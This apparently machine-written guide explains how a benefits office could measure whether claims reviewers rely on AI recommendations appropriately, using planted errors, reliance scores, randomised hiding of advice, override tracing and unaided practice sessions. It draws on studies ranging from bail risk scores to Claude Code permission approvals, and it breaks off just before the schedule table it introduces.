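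### Measures that need the person's own first answer

When Ana accepts a wrong refusal, her hit rate goes down, but the office can't tell whether the AI talked her out of the right answer or she would have refused the claim anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters, especially ethically. To measure it, they have people decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. They use two scores:

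- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept the right answer.
- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the right answer.

In the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary claims, the reviewer alone is right on 44 and the AI alone is right on 114. If she keeps her answer on 33 of the 44 and switches to the AI's on 57 of the 114, her relative self-reliance is 75% and her relative AI reliance is 50%. Including the 836 claims that both got right at the start, she makes 926 correct decisions, fewer than the AI's 950. To beat the AI while still keeping her answer on those 33, she would have to switch on at least 82 of the 114.

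Her hit rate would be only 33 out of 50, or 66%, because there are 6 more claims that she and the AI both got wrong. The AI talked her out of 11 right answers, which suggests that she defers to it too much. The other 6 errors are a problem with her own skill.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They chose the 16 reviews for each person so that half the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69%.

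They interpret the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, a relative AI reliance of 30% means people also kept their first answer in 70% of cases where the advice was right. Someone who ignored about seven in ten disagreements at random would get almost the same pair of scores, so each score has to be read alongside the other. With the highlighted words, people kept their first answer 69% of the time against wrong advice and 61% against right advice, which suggests they could tell the two apart slightly.

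These measures also leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start. That makes sense for measuring reliance, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on in those cases. But the 6 claims on which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake then never affect her score, and those are the mistakes the office is least likely to notice.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real jobs have no such step and that people may become attached to their first guess. A good score in a two-step test therefore doesn't show that a reviewer would resist wrong advice shown from the start. The extra step may not help people catch errors, either. In an experiment described in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had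 to give their own assessment first took longer but were no better at overseeing the AI.

Some reviewers will also put little effort into a first answer if they know the AI's answer is coming. This leaves fewer cases with a right first answer, so their relative self-reliance can look fine despite the low effort. The office can check for this by comparing the accuracy of their first answers with their accuracy in an unaided session.

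Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing ways to classify the same behaviour. For example, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. An office that compares its scores with published ones should therefore compare the formulas rather than the names. Its reviewers will probably also behave differently from the studies' participants, since 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise.

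### When nobody knows the correct answer

Every score so far except the override rate requires knowing the correct answer for each claim. That answer is known for planted errors, but for live claims it comes only from a recheck or an appeal. A hit rate based on appeals would miss nearly all wrong approvals, since people seldom appeal against money they shouldn't have received, and would include only those wrong refusals that claimants had the time and confidence to challenge.

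The "good reason" claims may have no single correct answer. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness. The benefits office could set a standard for "good reason" by having three experienced caseworkers decide each test claim separately. H and F would then measure how well a reviewer agrees with the panel.

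Treating the panel's answer as correct is reasonable only where its members agree. Suppose all three caseworkers give the same answer on 70 of 100 claims and split two to one on the other 30. A reviewer who sides with the minority on a split claim hasn't clearly made a mistake, so the office should calculate H and F from the 70 unanimous claims. On the other 30, it can measure advice influence, which is how much a decision changes when only the recommendation changes, because this doesn't require a correct answer.

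The office could also count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their first answer after seeing its advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, eight studies used each measure. The office wouldn't need to know the correct answers to use either one, but without them it couldn't tell whether people were right to agree or to change their answers.

### Time, edits and written reasons

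Records of how people work are useful supporting evidence. A reviewer who refuses a claim after eight seconds can't have read a six-page file. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since ten minutes may include a phone call, and even real effort may not improve the decision. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds, but the slower group was not significantly more accurate.

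Where the AI drafts text, such as the letter explaining a refusal, the office can count how many drafts reviewers edit. A low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. Even if the rate is high, most of the edits may be to punctuation, so someone should check a sample and count only the edits that changed a fact, a reason or the outcome.

Written reasons are more informative because the office can compare them with the file. A checker can look up "the payslip on page six shows lower income" but not "the recommendation seems wrong." But if the office asks for reasons only when reviewers override the AI, accepting the recommendation becomes easier than overriding it. The office could instead ask for one sentence on a random 2% of all decisions, including acceptances, or 20 a month for each reviewer.

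These signs are most useful together. According to *Measuring What Matters*, the most reliable numerical sign that people trust an AI too much is that they accept most recommendations and rarely look at the explanations. At the benefits office, a reviewer who accepts nearly every recommendation and seldom opens a file fits this pattern, so there is good reason to give her extra planted errors.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

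A person can also supervise an AI agent without approving each step, so a high approval rate doesn't always mean she has stopped checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could have it approve everything automatically, and they could interrupt it while it worked.

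Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Someone who looked only at approvals could therefore wrongly conclude that experienced users had given up control. Anthropic attributes the pattern to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

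This is plausible, but the interruption rate has the same weakness as the override rate, because it doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. By Claude's own classification, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that software is unusually easy to test and review. Automatic approval could also raise the rate by itself, since people who aren't asked for permission can stop a bad action only by interrupting.

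Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with a known right answer. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. To find out how carefully people check such requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

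The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a 97% approval rate can coexist with very poor checking. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, though plans may also need changing more often than single commands do.

Anthropic published the test to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But it gives only hit rates for this test, and calculating d′ for the testers or the check also requires the share of safe commands each rejected. Without that share, nobody can tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or had become reluctant to reject anything. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their d′ would be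 about 0.8 and their c about 1.5.

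## Varying the advice to see whether the person's judgement matters

To measure how far a reviewer's decisions depend on advice in general, the office has to find out what would have happened to the same claim with a different recommendation or a different reviewer. Planted errors only show how she responds to bad advice, and they don't help with claims where neither answer is clearly wrong.

The second comparison is easy to set up. The office gives the same claim to ten reviewers, five with the AI's recommendation and five without. If the five without it split three to two and the other five all follow it, the recommendation probably produced their agreement. Agreement is still welcome in itself, since a claimant's money shouldn't depend on who reviews the claim.

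### Calculating advice influence

Advice influence is the difference in decision rates on comparable cases when only the recommendation changes. Suppose reviewers refuse 90% of a set of claims when the screen shows "refuse", and 15% of comparable claims when it shows "approve":

advice influence = 90% − 15% = 75 percentage points.

If nobody reacts against the advice, reviewers would refuse 15 of every 100 such claims and approve another 10, whatever the screen showed. They would follow the recommendation on the other 75, whichever way it went.

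The claims have to be comparable because a reviewer and an accurate AI will often agree even when neither influences the other. Suppose half of all claims deserve refusal, the AI is right on 95% of them, and a reviewer who never sees its recommendations is right on 88%. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will refuse 84% of the claims the AI would refuse and 16% of those it would approve. The gap is 68 points even though her advice influence is zero. The office therefore can't calculate influence from its ordinary records.

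### Sound reliance or lost judgement

An influence of 75 points is alarming for some claims and reasonable for others. To tell which, the office needs to use claims with known answers and split the results by whether the recommendation was right. In this invented example, different reviewers see each claim with no recommendation, the right one, or the wrong one.

| Type of claim | Correct with no recommendation | Correct with the right one | Correct with the wrong one | Advice influence |
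|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains the answer | 88% | 98% | 23% | 75 points |
| The answer is in a tax record that only the AI can read | 50% | 97% | 22% | 75 points |

When every claim appears with both recommendations, influence equals accuracy with the right recommendation minus accuracy with the wrong one. In the first row, right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice removes 65. These reviewers can judge the claims themselves but stop doing so when a recommendation appears. In the second row, reviewers without the AI are guessing, so it is sensible for them to follow a system that is right 95% of the time. Their own judgement still doesn't decide those claims, and more training won't change that because what they lack is access to the tax record.

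Checking the office's 5-point limit on "good reason" claims takes a lot of data. If 40 reviewers decide 40 claims each, half with each recommendation, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 107 claims, or 17 hours of work, per reviewer. One reviewer's 40 claims would give a margin of about 31 points, so the office can apply this limit only to the whole team.

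### Showing advice on some cases and hiding it on others

The first field trial to randomize whether judges saw risk scores ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can leave on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or must deposit money first (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, contributes to a recommendation of one or the other. Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

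*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 first arrests. The table shows how often the judge required cash bail.

| What the score recommended | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) | +8 points |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) | −3 points |
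| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) | 0 points |

With the score hidden, the judge required cash 28 percentage points more often in cases where the score favoured it, because the judge's decisions and the score were based on similar facts. Showing the score widened the gap to 40 points, so only about 12 points came from the advice. The overall rate hardly changed because the judge required cash more often where the score favoured it and less often where it didn't. An office that compared only its overall refusal rates with the AI on and off could miss this influence completely.

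This design also makes influence look small. The judge's decisions differed from the hidden score in 30% of cases, so even always following the score could have raised agreement by only 30 points, and it rose by 5.6. At the benefits office, a reviewer who copied every recommendation would change only 158 decisions in 1,000 compared with working alone.

It is harder to establish whether the advice improved the decisions, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this problem, because both groups contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If fewer people receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble when the judge sees the score, more must have received cash bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the error rates of the two groups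 without knowing which individual decisions were wrong. They found no significant difference. They also found that always following the score would have produced more needless cash bail, so the judge's limited deference was not obviously a mistake.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), found a larger shift among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, who received signature bonds in 58% of cases when the score was hidden and 45% when it was shown. But new crimes, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail deterred few people. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

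A newer trial of the same instrument covers 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges made the first decision from paper files. The counts in *Triage Score* by Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) imply that where the score recommended release without cash bail, judges required cash in about 80% of cases when the score was hidden and 72% when it was shown. Where it recommended against this, showing it made almost no difference. In Wisconsin the clearer shift was towards cash bail, so a supplier's figure for how much its score influences decisions in one office is a poor guide to its influence in another.

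Researchers have begun to run similar comparisons with language models. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. How convincing people find an adviser is therefore a poor measure of its influence on them. As in Wisconsin, though, the advice could have moved people in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

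All these comparisons depend on the advice having reached the person. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes Pennsylvania judges' non-use of a sentencing tool partly to problems with how its information reached them. The benefits office should log what appeared on each screen and which recommendations it hid. It should also tell reviewers that it hides recommendations at random, or they may take a blank as a sign that the AI was unsure. The AI's instructions invited that inference in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026).

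A less obvious assumption is that seeing advice on one claim doesn't change how a reviewer handles the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They separate four effects, illustrated here with invented accuracy figures:

| Reviewers' experience with the AI | Accuracy |
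|---|---|
| Never had it | 88% |
| Using it for the first time | 96% |
| Using it after six months | 94% |
| Working without it after six months of use | 84% |

The immediate effect is +8 points (96 − 88) and the habituation effect is −2 (94 − 96), which add up to a global effect of +6. The skilling effect, from losing the AI after long use, is −4 (84 − 88). If the office hid the recommendation on random claims, and this partial use changed reviewers as much as constant use would, the office would compare 94% with 84%. It would report a benefit of 10 points instead of 6, because the AI would already have changed the reviewers who decide the comparison claims.

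Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop on staggered dates. This design separates all four effects but gives noisier estimates, and dividing 40 reviewers among so many groups would leave only a few in each.

Hiding advice also raises an ethical problem, since two people before the same judge go through different procedures. Law360 reported that activists consider it unethical to randomise "treatments" such as legal aid and bail. The Wisconsin trial was well justified because nobody knew whether the score helped, and a judge made the decision either way. Hiding advice from an AI already known to prevent mistakes calls for the same safeguards as an unaided session.

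### Altering the advice on past cases

A good AI seldom gives wrong advice, so testers learn little about how people respond to bad advice by hiding and showing the AI's real recommendations. They can observe many more responses to bad advice by changing the recommendation on past cases.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps of 60 and 37 points are very large, but some of the difference may reflect harder images, because the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms.

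A trial with a language model avoided that problem by giving different people different advice on the same cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training didn't fully protect these physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

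Another option is to leave the AI's real mistakes in place and record people's answers before and after they see its advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians answering 16 dermatology questions each. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. This is better than blind deference, but physicians resisted a wrong answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of the AI's citations supported it, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did.

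The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so questions with plausible citations for a wrong answer may simply be harder. The benefits office could test the effect of citations directly by showing the same wrong recommendation with and without a quotation from the benefit rules.

If the office's own test reversed half the recommendations on claims with clear answers, the AI would be right only half the time, and reviewers would soon ignore it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, used a simulated system that was right 75% of the time and told participants that it could make mistakes, but not how often. The office could do the same with 40 past claims. It would divide its reviewers into four groups of ten and give each group wrong recommendations on a different ten claims. Every claim would then appear with both recommendations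 across the groups, and each reviewer would see 30 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. A 25% error rate still makes the AI look worse than it is, so the test may understate its normal influence.

Being watched may also make people follow advice less often. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how people want to appear to others, the control group followed AI advice at a rate of 44%, and the treatment group's rate was 4.5 percentage points lower. When a test alters a recommendation, the reason shown with it must also fit the altered version, or reviewers will notice the mismatch instead of the error.

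Altered recommendations call for the same protection of claimants and the same openness with staff as planted errors.

### When a fault changes the advice

Sometimes a malfunction changes the advice, creating a natural experiment in which researchers can compare decisions afterwards. The best-known example comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The system labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", although workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

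A fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. When the score shown was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have been labelled mandatory about equally often whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

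That last comparison comes closest to measuring how much the advice influenced workers, because the displayed score varies while the recalculated risk stays the same. It suggests that the advice had very little influence on those cases. Yet the investigation rate for such cases rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The tool may have made workers more alert to risk in general, but the study can't establish that.

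The fault did not occur at random, which weakens the natural experiment. It replaced real information with zeros, so it could affect only families who had something on record, and workers could still see much of that record elsewhere. The recalculated scores also sometimes used facts that emerged later, such as a change in who the suspected perpetrator was. These scores are estimates of risk too, so a worker who departed from one wasn't necessarily wrong.

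De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the original records and their experience of deciding without a score. They ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They also point out that a randomised version would be unethical because it would deliberately show false scores for children who might be in danger. When a fault is accidental, the benefits office has a duty to the people affected, so it should reopen their claims before studying them. It can do both if it keeps the displayed recommendation, the corrected one and a copy of the file as it stood when the recommendation was shown.

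Comparing decisions before and after an AI is introduced is a weaker test than varying its advice. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most changes in release conditions happened at a step before the score was ready, so the score itself could have had at most a small effect on how judges set those conditions.

### Following overrides to the claimant

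A reviewer can resist bad advice without changing what happens to the person. In Utah, a later hearing can overturn the judge's first bail decision, and in Wisconsin some people with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority had asked for them to be held. The benefits office can check whether its reviewers' decisions take effect by tracing a random sample of overrides.

It should choose overrides that are at least 60 days old, so that late reversals have had time to appear. For each one, a checker compares the reviewer's decision with the team leader's action, the letter and the payment record. The quality team also decides each claim again without knowing whose decision prevailed. A sample of 200 might look like this:

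| What happened to the override | Overrides | Of these, correct on recheck |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect | 128 | 98 |
| A team leader reversed it | 46 | 31 |
| The payment system used the AI's recommendation anyway | 18 | 14 |
| It was still waiting for a signature | 8 | 7 |
| **Total** | **200** | **150** |

Only 64% of the overrides took effect, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Team leaders reversed 31 of the 150 correct overrides (21%) and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones (30%), so they stopped some mistakes but blocked about twice as many good corrections. The office should ask them what they looked at before reversing a decision, and whether they had opened the file. The payment system ignored another 18 overrides, so its software needs repair. Even one ignored override would have been reason enough to investigate.

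The sample leaves out overrides that reviewers never attempted because they expected a reversal. If reviewers whose team leaders often reverse overrides also override less on similar claims, discouragement is a likely cause.

The office can then combine the tracing with its other results. If reviewers override 60% of wrong recommendations and 65% of those overrides take effect, claimants benefit from a correction in only 39% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

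## Whether regular unaided work preserves ability

Unaided sessions show the benefits office what its reviewers can do alone, and also give them some practice. If that practice is enough, the sessions maintain the ability they measure; otherwise, they only record its decline. The office needs to consider separately whether the practice is enough for attention and for skill, because a reviewer's attention can lapse within an hour, while her skill fades over months.

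### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people use a flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated system handled the engine task, and they had to notice when that system failed. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then returned it to the system. In another, only people who had detected too few failures by then took it over. The comparison groups never took over the engine task.

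All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that spent ten minutes working manually detected significantly more afterward.

The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show why the manual period helped. Participants may have relearned what a healthy engine looks like on the display, or they may only have needed a break from watching it. If they only needed a break, a claims reviewer might benefit as much from taking a walk as from reviewing a claim unaided.

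Both schedules worked in the simulator. Assigning unaided work only after poor performance avoids interrupting people who are doing well, but it requires a score that quickly identifies who is doing badly. The office has no such score, because a month's planted errors are too few to compare reviewers reliably, and a lapse might be weeks old by the time the office saw a low score. Short unaided periods for everyone are more practical, with extra ones for reviewers whose scores are very low.

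Later research also gives reason for caution about using poor performance to trigger unaided work. Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between a person and a machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed arrangements, adaptive automation modestly improved how well people noticed and handled failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). The benefits were smallest and least consistent when a drop in the person's performance triggered the shift. In some of the experiments Johnson cites, this trigger increased fatigue and anxiety. Reviewers who know that a bad score leads to unaided work may well see that work as a punishment.

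The 0.30 doesn't estimate what unaided claims would do for the office, because many of the systems gave an overloaded person more help, whereas unaided claims take help away. Planted errors also help keep people alert, as they do at airports.

Johnson found very little evidence about skill. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Two had participants do the task by hand afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline.

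### The skills that fade first

Aviation researchers have studied the question for longer. In a study led from NASA, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded the pilots' performance.

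The 16 pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot and 5 of 48 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 11 of them said they practised without the autopilot at least sometimes.

The pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes on the tasks that required thinking. The researchers took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to work out their position and next step from older radio equipment, which none of them practised with. The researchers also secretly disabled the failure warnings and fed false readings to the instruments.

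About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% with the autopilot and its guidance display off. Performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how often a pilot's mind wandered under automation. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. However, 16 volunteers are too few to establish this, and nobody had tested them before they began using automation.

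An older experiment measured the loss directly. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and tested them again four months later. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of steps, calculate and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues see the same distinction in American rules, which let a pilot without passengers fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but withdraw permission to fly on instruments after six months.

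A claims reviewer relies almost entirely on the second kind of skill. To decide whether irregular pay puts a claimant over the limit, she has to remember the steps, do a calculation and notice the payslip that doesn't fit. Unlike those pilots, she isn't completely idle, because she sees claims all day. Her skill may last much longer than four months if she reads the files, but four months may be a fair estimate if she only presses the matching button.

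### Hand-flying on ordinary flights

In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, advises airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, not only in the simulator. Pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually the take-off and landing. The FAA wants them to hand-fly the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides each time, considering the weather, the traffic, and the crew's experience and fatigue.

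This document, also known as Advisory Circular 120-123, has no legal force. Binding rules require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall. The circular doesn't set a number of hours of hand flying for ordinary flights, and it advises airlines against setting one, such as ten hours a month, without validated scientific evidence.

That advice came from a committee of regulators and industry. In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9*, adopted in 2016, its working group wrote that it was "not aware of any current evidence to support a specific target". So aviation, one of the industries with the most experience of automation, recommends practice without knowing how much is enough.

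The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more hesitant about pilots practising with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", in service. It notes that the American guidance suggests extensive manual flight, but EASA calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It recommends that airlines then check their flight data for deviations, weigh these against the benefits and adjust their policy. European airlines' policies range from full automation except during take-off and landing to switching automation off whenever possible below a certain height.

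The benefits office faces a milder version of this disagreement. Practising on live claims keeps reviewers used to real work but risks real mistakes, which the office needs to count, as EASA asks airlines to do. Unlike an airline, the office can delay the outcome of a decision until somebody has checked it.

Two other pieces of the FAA's advice apply here. It advises airlines to add unexpected hand-flown exercises, because pilots know many of the standard ones so well that these may not reveal their true skill. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen the "two part-time jobs" claim in every session may have learned little beyond that claim. The FAA also advises airlines to have a plan for pilots to regain proficiency after short or long absences.

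### Answering before the AI does

Everyday work might preserve skill without separate practice if reviewers did more of the thinking themselves. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on essay writing in *Borrowed or kept?* They randomly assigned 900 people to three ways of working and analysed results from 659 of them.

One group had to submit their own position and an outline before they could open the AI panel. They then compared the AI's points with theirs, recorded at least one disagreement, judged which side was better supported, and wrote the final text in their own words. A second group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. Between 15 and 20 minutes later, everyone wrote another essay alone, and raters who didn't know which group each writer was in scored its reasoning from 1 to 7.

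People who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than people who had never had AI (d = −0.28). Those who had taken a position first scored 0.59 points higher than the adopters. They also scored slightly higher than the group without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes.

*Borrowed or kept?* partly fills the gap that Fan identified, because the researchers assigned how people used the AI instead of letting them choose. Its main weakness is that it lost more people from one group than from the others. The researchers excluded 69 people from the group without AI because their writing looked machine-made, a check that made no sense for the other two groups. Adding those people back left the difference at 0.38.

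The experiment can't show that taking a position first helped, because that group also compared, argued, rewrote and spent about a minute longer on the task. The adopters were also an extreme case, since few people are instructed to copy. The test came 20 minutes later, so it measured an immediate effect, not a permanent loss of skill.

For the office, the largest obstacle is time. A reviewer who first worked out her own answer to every claim would need 400 hours a month, and she has 160, so she can do this for a small share of claims at most. The office also has to make sure she does it, since 22% of the first group never submitted an acceptable outline even with the AI locked. The office shouldn't expect this to help her catch more errors, because the physicians who answered first were no better at overseeing the AI.

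### Practice that people can put off

A chess experiment suggests that reviewers would do less and less unaided work if a manager let them decide when they needed it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes the experiment, a 12-week training programme that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran with more than 200 students from chess clubs.

In both groups, an AI alerted students when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing the move, and gave feedback afterwards. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the software, the only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move. Students with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, and those without it improved by 64%.

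The students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last week. They also played 24% fewer training games. In surveys, many said that asking for help made the training less rewarding, and they knew they were relying on it too much. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within their reach. It was smaller for highly motivated students, but not for stronger players.

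The experiment shows that people can keep up a habit for 12 weeks while knowing it is bad for them. It doesn't show that people lose a skill they already have, because the students were still learning, or whether the alerts helped, because there was no group without AI. The FAA leaves hand-flying to the captain's judgement because a storm can make it dangerous. Practice poses no such danger for a claims reviewer, but she would probably put it off until her queue was short. The office should therefore set the dates and let a manager move a session by up to a month but not cancel it.

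Another option, based on the alerts, is for the AI to tell the reviewer to look at the payslip on page six and leave the decision to her. Nobody has tested whether this preserves a claims reviewer's skill, but it would at least require her to open the file.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Leaving out the recommendation on some claims could also change how reviewers treat the ones they do see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment from October in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. The AI advised one group on all eight, while the other group saw "No advice available" on two that the researchers picked at random. Everybody got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

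Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% when advice was constant and 53.3% when the AI sometimes gave none. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, which did not differ significantly. The confident group also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. Their acceptance fell during the session with constant advice but stayed roughly level with occasional gaps.

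None of these results measure skill, because the experiment took 15 minutes and nobody took a test without AI afterwards. The experiment also used only sound advice, so accepting more of it could do no harm. At the benefits office, the same change could lead confident reviewers to accept more errors. An office that starts having reviewers regularly handle claims without AI should therefore track its planted-error scores over the following months, and look at confident reviewers separately.

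### What hospitals propose and what they do

Hospitals have the same problem with higher stakes, and most of what they have published so far is opinion. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries in May. The survey found that 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, 86% considered simulation important for maintaining competence, and 78% wanted hospitals to monitor doctors' performance over time after introducing AI. Most (70%) also supported formal rules, including a minimum number of procedures without AI.

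These proposals come from people who mostly don't use such AI yet. The researchers invited specialists through professional networks and didn't measure anyone's skill. They also cite aviation as a precedent for minimum volumes, writing that the FAA mandates minimum manual flying hours, but the FAA's circular sets no such minimum and warns against quotas that have no evidence behind them.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting measures to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). This may keep harmful tools away from trainees, but to find out whether trainees are learning, the hospital has to test them without the tool.

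No trial appears to have tested whether any of these measures preserves doctors' skill. The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Its 19 doctors continued to do some examinations without AI, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, their mix of aided and unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it.

### A schedule for the benefits office

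The office still has to choose some intervals. The table gives one possible schedule and what each interval rests on.

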